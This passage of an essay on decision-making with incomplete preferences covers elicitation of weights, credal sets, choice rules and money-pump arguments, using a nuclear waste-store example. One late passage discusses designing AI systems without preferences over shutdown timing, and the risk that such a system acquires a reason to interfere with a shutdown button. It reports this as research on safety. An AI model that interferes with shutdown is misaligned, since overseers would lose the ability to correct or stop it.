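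The bound depends on correct answers. If the true weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the ministers wrongly answered "yes" to the first question, they would choose A and lose 14 points, more than the promised 12.5. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) criticises regret-driven questioning because it allows no mistakes (inconsistent answers can rule out every set of weights) and needs too much computation for a live conversation. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) reviews methods that tolerate some errors. One allows for a limited number of past answers being the wrong way round. Another keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer, so a mistake lowers the probability of the true weights instead of ruling them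 out.

The same review lists four aims for a good comparison. Neither option should dominate the other, the answer should be compatible with what the person has said so far, both answers should be about equally likely, and either answer should leave a set of weightings that is about equally wide in all directions. Comparing A with C again meets the third aim better than the safety question does, because it divides the triangle 56 to 44, while the safety question puts three quarters of the triangle on the "yes" side.

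Regret bounds do not carry over to new options. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about rules for allocating donor hearts. After a "no" to the first question, the ministers know that B is within 7.75 points of the best of these four designs. They still know little about the weights, so B could be much further behind a fifth design proposed next year. A country that will make many similar decisions may do better to estimate the weights themselves precisely. The paper also notes that minimax regret gives no advance limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given bound.

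Some analysts have to choose all their questions in advance, as in a printed survey. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) looks for the set of comparisons that gives the best worst-case result once all of them are answered, and proves that this problem is computationally hard in general when the list of options is fixed. People may also struggle to read the options when there are many objectives. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) shows users only a few attributes at a time, tells them to treat the rest as equal, and lets them answer that none of the attributes shown matters to them. Its questions use only options that exist, so users aren't drawn to one they can't have.

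The questioner also has to know when no question is needed. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests language models on this, points out that an acceptable action can be available even when preferences are incomplete. A model choosing between B and D for the ministers would have no reason to ask about weights, because no weights that fit the ranking could put D ahead of B.

### Working from comparisons of whole options

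A question such as "A or C?" gives information about weights without mentioning them. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, build a complete method on such comparisons, which they and others later called robust ordinal regression. Earlier methods of this kind found one utility function that agreed with the person's comparisons and used it to rank everything else. But many functions usually agree with them, and choosing one is arbitrary. Greco and colleagues keep them all and report two relations:

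- Option a is *necessarily* at least as good as b if every function that fits the comparisons gives a at least as high a value.
- Option a is *possibly* at least as good as b if at least one such function does.

To find out which holds, a computer calculates the smallest and largest values that U(a) − U(b) can take. The preference is necessary if the smallest value is zero or more, and possible if the largest value is zero or more. In the waste triangle, the smallest value of B's score minus D's is 5.7, so B is necessarily better than D. B's score minus C's runs from −8 to 11, so each is possibly better than the other. More comparisons can only add necessary preferences and remove possible ones.

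Greco and colleagues illustrate the method with a firm that is hiring a sales manager. The agency has scored the candidates on sales experience, international experience and human qualities, and the chief executive has interviewed four of them. He thinks Ferret and Frechet are equally good, Fourny is less suitable, and Fleichman less suitable still. The method can use these judgements to compare candidates he has not met, such as Yu. Frechet scores higher than Yu on all three criteria. Since Ferret is as good as Frechet, Ferret is necessarily at least as good as Yu, although Yu scores 64 for human qualities and Ferret only 25. The executive can also add a less certain judgement about someone he has not interviewed, and the method lists separately the conclusions that depend on it.

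The waste analysts have assumed throughout that a point of cost saving is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Greco and colleagues' method drops this assumption and requires only that a higher score is never worse. This is more realistic, but it weakens the conclusions. Suppose a store is affordable only if its cost saving is at least 50, so that scores below 50 are worth nothing on that objective and scores of 50 or more are worth the full amount. D, with 60, then gets the full amount and B, with 45, gets nothing. If the three objectives have nearly equal weights that still fit the ministers' ranking, D easily beats B. B's dominance over D therefore depends on the straight-line scores as well as on the ranking.

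Sometimes no function fits all the comparisons. According to Greco and colleagues, the person may have made a mistake, have unstable preferences, be thinking of a criterion that is missing from the model, or have preferences that are not additive. A computer can find the smallest groups of statements whose removal would restore consistency, and the person then decides which to withdraw. The analyst should not rush to delete any. For example, a minister who insists that D is better than B contradicts the ranking of the weights, but may be thinking of acceptance by residents.

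The necessary relation often leaves the top few options unranked. Corrente and colleagues, who use blank cards to record the strength of preferences, also use SMAA. They draw a large sample of the functions that fit the person's answers and count how often each option comes out ahead. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) does something similar for a dean comparing students. It draws 100,000 sets of weights because results taken only from the corners of the feasible set could be biased. The corners are enough to prove dominance, but they are extreme weightings and poorly represent the ones in between.

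### When the attitude to risk is uncertain

So far only the weights have been uncertain. When the results are uncertain too, people also have to know how much risk they will accept, which few can state exactly. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) consider every utility function that fits some partial facts about a person, such as that the person is averse to risk or prefers one particular lottery to another. They then apply maximin to these functions, choosing the decision with the highest expected utility under the least favourable one. Researchers call this preference robust optimisation, and *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) credits Armbruster and Delage with developing it first. They put the problem in a form that computers can solve even when there are infinitely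 many possible functions and a continuous range of decisions, such as how to divide a budget.

Suppose the ministers have chosen a design and are comparing two building contracts. One has a fixed price and is certain to save 50 points out of a possible 100. The other has a 0.6 chance of saving 100 and a 0.4 chance of saving nothing. Set U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, so the risky contract has an expected utility of 0.6 under every utility function. The analysts know that the ministers are either averse to risk or neutral towards it, so each extra point saved adds no more utility than the one before. U(50) is therefore at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 if the ministers are neutral.

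The worst-case rule compares 0.5 with 0.6 and picks the risky contract, even though both the method and the people it is applied to are cautious. This happens because the rule guards against the least favourable utility function, which here is the one with no aversion to risk, and not against a bad result for the budget.

One answer can reverse the choice. Suppose the ministers would rather save 30 points for certain than take an even chance of 100 or nothing. Then U(30) is at least 0.5. The utility curve has to go from there to 1 at 100 without ever getting steeper, so

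U(50) ≥ 0.5 + (20/70) × 0.5 = 0.64

The fixed price is now better than the risky contract under every remaining function. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of risk aversion, because without it the same answer would show only that U(50) is at least 0.5. If the assumption were false, as it would be for ministers willing to gamble to avoid going over budget, the conclusion could be false too.

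*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) warns that the worst-case choice can be too cautious when the set of functions is large, so it uses a formula to shrink the set. That needs care. If the analysts moved each corner of the waste triangle halfway to the centre, C's largest regret would fall from 20 to about 10 without anyone having answered a question, and the true weights could easily lie in the part they cut off.

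*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) shrinks the set by asking more questions instead. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) does the same for people who also misjudge probabilities, such as by giving too much weight to unlikely disasters. It asks them to compare pairs of options and uses their answers to narrow down both their utility function and how they distort probabilities. This is more realistic for many people, but more has to be learned from each answer, and ministers may not want their own misjudgements of probability to decide where a country puts its waste. They would first have to say whether a strong dislike of a one-in-a-million leak is part of their goal or an error in estimating the risk.

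## When the probabilities are imprecise as well

Ministers deciding on a country's first waste store need to know how likely a leak is, as well as how much they would dislike one. Engineers may only be able to give a range for the probability. If the ministers are also unsure how much weight to give a leak, more research on only one of these questions may not settle the choice.

### Sets of probabilities

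People who do not know the probabilities sometimes treat every possible state of the world as equally likely. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2019) shows how this can go wrong with the example of an investor who compares stocks under three economic scenarios. With equal probabilities, one stock has an average payoff of 41 and another 40.3. The investor then splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. This changes none of the payoffs, but the averages become 36.25 and 42.5, so the investor switches stocks.

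A credal set avoids this by including every probability distribution that fits the evidence. Each option then has a range of expected values, from its lower expectation to its upper expectation. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. A person can choose one of six bets, with payoffs in units of utility.

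| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Bet 2 has the highest expected payoff if the chance of heads is below 0.4, bet 3 if it is between 0.4 and 2/3, and bet 1 if it is above 2/3. So someone who picks a probability from the range arbitrarily is also picking the bet arbitrarily.

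### Rules for choosing with a credal set

*Interval dominance* removes an option if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. It removes bet 4, because bet 4 is worth at most 2.30 and bet 5 is always worth 2.35. The test is crude, because it can compare two options under different probabilities when only one can be true. It would still have removed design D from the waste example, since D scores at most 56.7 and B scores at least 62.

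*Maximality* compares options under the same probability and removes an option if some rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Bets 1 and 6 have almost the same range, but bet 1's expected value is higher by 0.19 when the chance of heads is 28 percent and by 0.02 when it is 70 percent, so maximality removes bet 6 as well.

*E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Bet 5 fails because the better of bets 2 and 3 is always worth at least 2.4. Under the definitions in De Bock (2020), *Archimedean Choice Functions*, a maximal option has to do at least as well as each rival under some distribution, which can differ from rival to rival, while an E-admissible option has to do at least as well as all its rivals under the same distribution.

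*Gamma-maximin* picks the option with the highest lower expectation, which is bet 5.

These rules have close counterparts for sets of weights.

| Rule | Bets that remain | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Comparing each option's range of scores |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Removing dominated options |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | Keeping potentially optimal options |
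| Gamma-maximin | 5 | Maximin |

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and no maximal option is ruled out by interval dominance. Gamma-maximin always picks a maximal option, but as bet 5 shows, that option may not be E-admissible. Bet 5 has the same weakness as option Z in the earlier example with two objectives. Choosing bet 2 with a 20 percent chance and bet 3 with an 80 percent chance gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

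Interval dominance requires the least computation. With 1,000 options, it needs 2,000 lower and upper expectations, while maximality needs 999,000. Troffaes therefore suggests using interval dominance first to shorten the list. He also points out that better evidence can only shorten the list under the first three rules in the table. Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even when people know nothing about the probabilities, so the result does not show how much the choice depends on missing evidence.

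*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) reviews objections to both E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin thought Levi's approach, E-admissibility, allowed too much risk. In one example, the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and E-admissibility rules out a safe option but allows two bets whose expected utility could be as low as −197. But as with option Z, some random mixture of the bets has a higher expected utility than the safe option under every probability in the set. The objection therefore applies only to people who dislike not knowing the chances, and Gamma-maximin suits them better.

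Pittarelli thinks Gamma-maximin can be too cautious. If one option is worth between 4.8 and 6 and another between 4.7 and 950, it picks the first because its minimum is 0.1 higher. Pittarelli prefers a rule based on one by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which scores each option by a weighted average of its lower and upper expectations. The second option then wins unless the weight on the lower expectation is above about 0.9999. The ministers would have to choose that weight, though, and they can't derive it from the evidence about leaks.

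Comparing only the ranges of expected payoff can also rule out an option that is best under some of the probabilities the evidence allows. In Denœux's example, the evidence about the three scenarios gives one stock an expected payoff between 29.0 and 35.6 and another between 30.2 and 54.8. Hurwicz's rule picks the second stock whatever the weight, because its range is better at both ends. But the evidence allows probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 for the three scenarios, which give the first stock an expected payoff of 31.4 and the second only 30.2. Both stocks are therefore E-admissible.

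### Which uncertainty to reduce

Suppose the ministers must decide how later generations would retrieve the waste. Retrieving all of it has a utility of 1, and retrieving none has a utility of 0. Option R is an untested robot system. The engineers put the chance that it will retrieve everything between 0.5 and 0.6, and if it fails it will retrieve nothing. Option S uses conventional shafts, which are certain to give access to part of the waste. The ministers prefer this partial retrieval to a 0.4 chance of full retrieval, but they prefer a 0.7 chance of full retrieval to partial retrieval. Option S therefore has a utility between 0.4 and 0.7.

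Let q be the chance that the robots work and u the utility of partial retrieval. R is worth q and S is worth u. The difference, q − u, could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, so neither option is better under every combination. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, extend E-admissibility to such cases by keeping every option that is best for some pair of a probability distribution and a utility function. This keeps both R and S. Maximin over all the pairs picks R, because R is worth at least 0.5 and S could be worth only 0.4. Minimax regret gives a tie, because either option could be worth 0.2 less than the other.

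The engineers could build a prototype and measure q exactly. But every possible value of q, from 0.5 to 0.6, lies inside the range for u, so whatever they find, S will still be better under some of the ministers' acceptable utilities and R under others. The measurement could, however, break the tie in minimax regret. If q turned out to be 0.6, for example, choosing R could lose at most 0.1, while choosing S could lose as much as 0.2.

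Learning more about u, the value of partial retrieval, can settle the choice. Whatever the robots' chance of success, S is better if u is above 0.6 and R is better if u is below 0.5, so the exact chance matters only if u is in between. Before paying for a prototype, the ministers should therefore ask whether they would rather have partial retrieval for certain or a 0.6 chance of full retrieval.

Analysts can run the same check on larger problems. They fix the probabilities at each possible value in turn and see whether the remaining uncertainty about the utilities could change the choice, then do the same with the utilities fixed. When the probabilities and utilities vary independently, an option's largest and smallest leads over a rival occur at combinations of a corner of the probability set and a corner of the utility set. The retrieval example has only four such combinations.

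### Comparing outcomes and the differences between them

The ministers could give a range for u because they were willing to compare partial retrieval with gambles. People who find such comparisons too hard may still be able to rank outcomes and say that one improvement is bigger than another. In 2018, Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Thomas Augustin developed a method for using such statements, and in the later paper Jansen and colleagues apply it to decisions with several objectives.

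A preference system contains two orders, and either can be incomplete. One ranks outcomes. The other ranks exchanges, such as replacing outcome b with outcome a. A utility function fits the system if

- u(a) ≥ u(b) whenever a is at least as good as b
- u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) whenever replacing b with a is at least as big an improvement as replacing d with c

A strict preference requires a strict inequality, and the worst and best outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1. One option dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that fits and every distribution in the credal set.

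Jansen and colleagues add a threshold, δ. If someone strictly prefers one outcome to another, the utilities of the two outcomes must differ by at least δ. If they judge one improvement strictly bigger than another, the bigger one must add at least δ more utility than the other.

To test whether X dominates Y, a computer solves one linear program for each corner of the credal set. It looks for the utilities that are least favourable to X:

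minimise Σ u(outcome) × [P(X gives the outcome) − P(Y gives the outcome)]

subject to the inequalities above. X dominates Y if none of the minimums is negative.

Suppose the ministers withdraw their range for u. They now say only that going from no retrieval to partial retrieval is a bigger improvement than going from partial to full. That gives u ≥ (1 − u) + δ. Since they also strictly prefer full retrieval to partial, 1 − u ≥ δ. Together these mean that

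(1 + δ)/2 ≤ u ≤ 1 − δ

To compare S with R, the computer minimises u − q twice, first with q = 0.5 and then with q = 0.6. If δ is 0, u can be as low as 0.5 and the minimums are 0 and −0.1, so S does not dominate R. If δ is 0.2, u is at least 0.6 and the minimums are 0.1 and 0, so S dominates R. The largest δ that allows any solution is 1/3, at which u can only be 2/3.

The threshold can therefore turn a rough comparison into an exact utility. This is justified only if the ministers can say that every difference they have noticed is at least δ. Raising δ just to get a clearer answer could exclude the true utility, just as shrinking the triangle of weights could.

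Jansen and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on six algorithms, which they score for running time, performance and explainability. The sizes of differences in the first two scores are meaningful, but the explainability scores only rank the algorithms. One improvement counts as at least as big as another if it is at least as big on both running time and performance, and its range of explainability scores contains the other's. There are five possible scenarios, and the analysts know only their order from most to least likely. The credal set therefore has five corners, ranging from certainty about the most likely scenario to equal probabilities for all five.

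| Information used | Algorithms that remain |
|---|---|
| Only whether one algorithm is at least as good on every score in every scenario | All six |
| Both orders and the probabilities, δ = 0 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| The same, δ at half its maximum | 1 and 4 |
| The same, δ at its maximum | 1 |

Nobody had to weight the three scores. The analysts' information narrows the six algorithms to three, but narrowing them further to one depends entirely on the threshold. In 2022, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin also worked with Malte Nalenz on using this kind of dominance to compare classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories.

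### Beliefs and values that belong together

In the retrieval example, any chance in the engineers' range could go with any utility in the ministers' range. When people disagree, each person may instead have their own probability and their own utility. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the rock around the store will stay dry and gives partial retrieval a utility of 0.2. An engineer gives 0.8 for both. They are comparing two plans:

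- Plan K gives partial retrieval if the rock stays dry. If it gets wet, there is a 0.45 chance of full retrieval and otherwise no retrieval.
- Plan L gives a 0.55 chance of full retrieval if the rock stays dry, and otherwise no retrieval. If it gets wet, there is partial retrieval.

| | Chance of dry rock | Utility of partial retrieval | Value of K | Value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
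| Engineer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Averages of their inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

Both people prefer K, but someone who averages their probabilities and their utilities will choose L.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, give a general result that they first published in 1989. Suppose two people have different probabilities and different utilities but agree that some prize is better than another. Then their own two probability-utility pairs are the only ones that respect every strict preference they share. This set of pairs is not convex, because a convex set would also contain every average of the two.

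The geologist and the engineer could average their final values instead. K would then be worth 0.565 and L 0.435, which preserves their shared preference. But no single probability and single utility scale produce these averages for every plan. With a 0.5 chance of dry rock, partial retrieval would have to be worth 0.68 if the rock is dry and 0.32 if it is wet, which economists call a state-dependent utility. *The shape of incomplete preferences* deals with sets of such state-dependent expected utilities, which are typically convex even though sets of probability-utility pairs need not be. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) also notes that the sets of expected utilities in Seidenfeld and colleagues' theory are convex.

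Seidenfeld and colleagues extend the idea of incomplete preferences to events whose probabilities are not given. They assume that strict preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, and they prove that a set of expected utilities can represent such preferences. With two further axioms, the set consists of probability-utility pairs in which the value of an outcome is almost the same in every state. Because the set of pairs may not be convex, they could not use the usual proof, which separates convex sets with a plane.

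Analysts should therefore record which beliefs and values go together. If they reported only that the chance and the utility each lie between 0.2 and 0.8, they would allow a chance of 0.2 with a utility of 0.8, which neither person holds. Under that pair, L beats K by 0.75 to 0.52, so the analysts would miss a preference that both people share. But if the ranges describe one person who is unsure about each number separately, that combination belongs in the set.

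In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices between lotteries that many people find reasonable but that violate independence. Miranda and Zaffalon point out in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory* (2022) that theories with sets of both probabilities and utilities still cannot accommodate these choices, because they keep the linear utility scale of the standard theory.

### The limits of ranking alone

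Making decisions would be easier if people only had to rank outcomes by preference and events by likelihood. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) examines a natural way to use such rankings, which is to prefer one act to another if it is more likely to give the better result. In the retrieval example, this rule selects the robots whenever their chance of success is above 0.5, even if partial retrieval were worth 0.99, because the rule doesn't depend on how much better one result is than another.

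The rule can also produce cyclic preferences, as counting advantages did with Thoma's three flats. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, the first act beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. To prevent such cycles, they judge how likely an event is by its most plausible state alone. They then show that if preferences over acts follow the rule and also satisfy most of Savage's axioms for expected utility, the person's uncertainty has to take roughly this form and cannot be an ordinary probability.

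The resulting decisions tend to be either risky or indecisive. If people can rank all the states by plausibility, they act as if the most plausible one were certain. If they cannot, the rule leaves many acts unranked. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with Savage's example of a cook who has a five-egg omelette and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the omelette, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. Under the rule, the cook should break the egg straight into the omelette if it is more likely to be fresh, and throw it away if it is more likely to be rotten. If both are equally likely, all three acts tie, so using the cup is never the single best choice.

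Most cooks would use the cup because washing it is little trouble and a rotten egg ruins the omelette. Suppose the egg has a 0.9 chance of being fresh. A six-egg omelette is worth 100, a five-egg omelette 80 and no omelette 0, and washing the cup subtracts 2. Using the cup then has an expected value of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 78 = 96, compared with 90 for breaking the egg straight into the omelette.

Dubois and colleagues recommend a cautious rule that chooses the cup when the cook has little idea whether the egg is fresh. Like Amgoud and Prade's method, it requires the cook to rate plausibility and preference on the same scale, so the cook again has to supply more than two rankings. Another way to supply more than rankings is to compare improvements. If the engineers had put the robots' chance of success between 0.4 and 0.5, the ministers could have chosen the shafts just by saying that going from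 no retrieval to partial retrieval matters more than going from partial to full.

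## Making a series of choices with incomplete preferences

A government usually chooses a design for a waste store in stages. It picks one, reconsiders when engineers offer a new version, and may reconsider again before building starts. Ministers who cannot rank two designs may reasonably pick either. But if they do this several times in a row, they can end up with a design that is worse by their own standards than one they picked earlier.

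### How acceptable swaps add up to a loss

Suppose the ministers are considering designs B and C, and a contractor finds a cheaper way to build C. The improved version, C-plus, matches C on safety (70) and reversibility (50) but scores 93 for cost saving instead of 90. The ministers are sure that cost saving deserves at least a little weight, so C-plus beats C under every feasible weighting. They cannot rank B against either version. B leads C-plus by almost 11 points when safety and reversibility share nearly all the weight, and trails it by 8.7 when all three objectives have equal weight.

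The ministers adopt C-plus. An adviser suggests switching to B, and they agree because B is not worse than C-plus. Another adviser then suggests switching from B to C, and they agree again because C is not worse than B. They now have C and have lost 3 points of cost saving for nothing.

Each swap has a feasible weighting that supports it, but no single weighting supports both, because a weighting that ranked B at least as high as C-plus, and C at least as high as B, would also have to rank C at least as high as C-plus. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because an exploiter could repeat it and collect a little money each time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this version non-forcing, since the ministers' preferences allow each swap without requiring it. Circular preferences, like those of the flat-hunter who counts advantages, are more dangerous because they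 make each swap look like an improvement.

The ministers can also miss a gain. Suppose they start with C and can get C-plus only by first switching to B. Their preferences allow them to stay with C.

### Three defences

The table shows the requirements of three possible rules and their outcomes in these two cases. The first row is the careless policy that creates the problem.

| Rule | What to remember | What to foresee | Starting with C-plus | Starting with C |
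|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that is not worse | Nothing | Nothing | May end with C | May stay with C |
| Keep the status quo unless a change is better under every weighting | The current plan | Nothing | C-plus | C |
| Choose a whole plan and hold to it | The chosen plan | Every offer | C-plus or B | C-plus or B |
| Refuse anything worse than an option already given up | Every past option | Nothing | C-plus or B | C-plus, B or C |

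*Keeping the status quo.* *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) deals with people whose beliefs form a credal set. They keep to their present plan unless an alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. *Marginal utility matters* describes a similar rule for people with conflicting attitudes, who may approve a change only if all their attitudes favour it. Every change the ministers accept under this rule is an improvement under all feasible weightings, so no series of changes can leave them with something worse than they had before.

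A person following the rule misses the gain because neither step, from C to B or from B to C-plus, is an improvement on its own. Bewley also requires a person's overall plan to be undominated, and proves that a plan can meet both conditions if new options do not interact with other choices. He acknowledges that in some simple cases no plan meets both. He describes favouring the status quo as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it.

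Bewley also gives an example in which failing to plan ahead leads to a worse result. Someone will have an income of 3 or 5 next period, thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3, and must decide how much to borrow now. An insurer might later offer cover against the lower income. A person who ignores this possibility may borrow 2, then refuse the cover if it is offered, because buying it is not better under every probability in the range. Borrowing slightly more at the start, and planning to buy a little cover if it became available, would have been better under every probability.

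Bewley takes the status quo to be whatever the person was already planning, which does not help ministers who have no plan yet. Sticking to the status quo also favours whichever design came first. Of two governments with the same goals, one could keep B and the other C, and neither would want to change.

*Holding to a whole plan.* Ministers who know which offers are coming can list every result they could reach, discard any that is worse than another on the list, and commit to one of the rest. This avoids both the loss and the missed gain, but someone has to keep to the plan. A minister who takes office after the switch to B may see no reason to refuse C, because C is not worse than B and C-plus is no longer available.

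*Remembering what one gave up.* If the new minister inherits a record showing that the government once had C-plus, this rule excludes C because it is worse than C-plus. But suppose that after switching to B, the ministers work out that their weights favour C over B. Refusing C would then leave them with a design they consider inferior to one they could have. The rule should therefore decide only between options that the ministers cannot otherwise rank.

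### Are incomplete preferences always exploitable?

Gustafsson argues that rational preferences must be complete, because a more elaborate series of offers can trap even a careful planner. In the simple trap, he blames the first swap, where the ministers gave up C-plus. At the second, they turned down only B, which is no better than the C they ended up with, so they have no reason to regret that choice. He concludes that people should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave them with a worse version of it and cannot leave them with anything better.

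An exploiter can turn this caution against them. Let C-minus be C with a cost saving of 87, and B-minus be B with a cost saving of 42 instead of 45. The ministers have C-plus and know that an exploiter will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as they accept one:

1. Swap C-plus for C.
2. Swap C-plus for C-minus.
3. Swap C-plus for B.
4. Swap C-plus for B-minus.

They reason backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, they cannot rank C-plus against B-minus, so they might choose either. At offer 3, accepting gives them B for certain. Refusing could lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B, so caution requires them to accept. At offer 2, accepting gives them C-minus and refusing therefore leads to B, and they might do either. At offer 1, accepting gives them C, while refusing could lead to C-minus and cannot lead to anything better than C, so caution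 again requires them to accept. They end up with C, although they could have kept C-plus by refusing all four offers.

This argument depends on what the ministers would do at offer 4. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. On that assumption, ministers who have turned down B have no reason to avoid B-minus.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that takes past options into account. At each step, people look ahead, find the plans that are acceptable at that point, and set aside any that was worse than another plan when both were available. At offer 4, the ministers would keep C-plus, because B-minus is worse than the B they just refused. Knowing this, they can safely refuse the earlier offers too. The rule never makes them choose something they like less, because it only decides between options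 they cannot rank.

Petersen proves that people who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even when results are uncertain. For people who make a new plan at each step, the proof requires that the chance of an event not depend on what they plan to do after it. It doesn't need this condition for people who reason backwards from the end. Petersen also shows that when results are certain, no series of offers can force a loss on people who ignore the future, as long as their preferences contain no cycles that include a strict preference. Gustafsson's four offers work only on people who look ahead and take his precautions.

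Gustafsson considers a similar defence, in which people keep to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. He concedes that his argument would fail if reason required them to do this, but he sees nothing irrational about leaving the plan at offer 4. By then B is gone, and the lost chance to have it is a sunk cost. He also thinks ministers need to take precautions even if they are certain they would keep C-plus. In his view, refusing offer 3 would be a mistake if they went on to choose B-minus, and whether a choice is a mistake cannot depend on what people actually do later.

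That last step is hard to accept, because ministers who are certain to keep C-plus run no risk by refusing offer 3. They only need a reliable habit of keeping to the plan, and don't have to show that leaving it would be irrational. The habit never makes them give up an option they prefer. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari to argue that people with incomplete preferences can still make a series of choices rationally. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that money-pump arguments, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. The four offers therefore give the ministers a good reason to adopt a rule for series of choices, but not to invent exact weights.

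Petersen's rule can make people look more decided than they are. After leaving C-plus for B, the ministers would refuse C as if they preferred B. *Why Not Subagents* claims that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must in effect be maximising a single utility function. This matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that lack preferences between being shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to interfere with a shutdown button. If a series of choices filled in the missing preferences, the system might acquire a reason to interfere.

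Petersen argues that the gaps in a system's preferences remain when it knows what choices lie ahead or can assign them probabilities. If it meets options it had never considered, some gaps may close in practice, but never all of them. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that once a system has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, and that its behaviour is what matters for safety. Petersen answered that the same system might choose differently if it faced the same options again, which a strict preference would rule out. They agreed that a lack of preference is not enough to make a system safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

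### A bonus in a closed box

Unranked options also make a single choice difficult when chance decides which of them a person gets. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discusses people who, like the walker offered a slightly lighter umbrella, still have no preference between two prizes when one gains a small bonus. *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes the resulting puzzle, called opaque sweetening, using two closed boxes. A coin toss has decided which prize is in which box, and one box also contains the bonus.

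The waste stores can replace the prizes. Suppose the ministers must sign one of two sealed contracts, one larger than the other. A coin toss has assigned B to one contract and C to the other. The larger contract also includes a discount worth 3 points of cost saving. B with the discount is B-plus.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large contract | B-plus | C-plus |
| Small contract | C | B |

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B is worth 64 and C is worth 68, so the small contract has an expected value of 66 and the large one 66.6. The large contract has the higher expected value under every feasible weighting, because both contracts offer an even chance of B or C and only the large one includes the discount. Hare's rule, prospectism, allows an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some complete set of preferences that agrees with the ones the person has. Prospectism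 therefore requires the large contract.

The ministers have no such preference when they consider each result of the toss separately. If the coin landed heads, they are choosing between B-plus and C, and if it landed tails, between C-plus and B. They cannot rank either pair, so they know they would have no preference if they saw inside the contracts. It seems odd that they should prefer the large contract only because they have not looked.

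Some philosophers reject prospectism in favour of a modest principle called Competitiveness, which permits any option that is certain to turn out no worse than the alternatives. The small contract meets that condition, so Competitiveness permits signing it even though its expected value is lower under every utility function.

A stronger principle would rank one gamble above another if the first is better under some results and not worse under any. Hedden shows that principles of this kind lead to cycles. For example, B beats a gamble that gives B-minus on heads and C-plus on tails, because B is better on heads and not worse on tails. That gamble in turn beats C, because it is not worse on heads and better on tails. So B should beat C. But by the same reasoning, a gamble that gives C-minus on heads and B-plus on tails implies that C should beat B. Competitiveness avoids this contradiction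 because it permits options without ranking them.

Competitiveness also permits the large contract, which is equally certain to turn out no worse. Both sides therefore allow the ministers to take the discount, and they disagree only about whether turning it down would be a mistake.

Prospectism needs a further rule for series of choices, because it allows each swap in the trap that leads from C-plus to C. Martin Peterson criticised prospectism with a money-pump argument in 2015. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) proposes a refinement that uses the whole set of possible complete preferences and resists Peterson's argument.

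### Ignorance and parity

The ministers may not know which of B and C they prefer, or they may have no preference to discover. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equally good.

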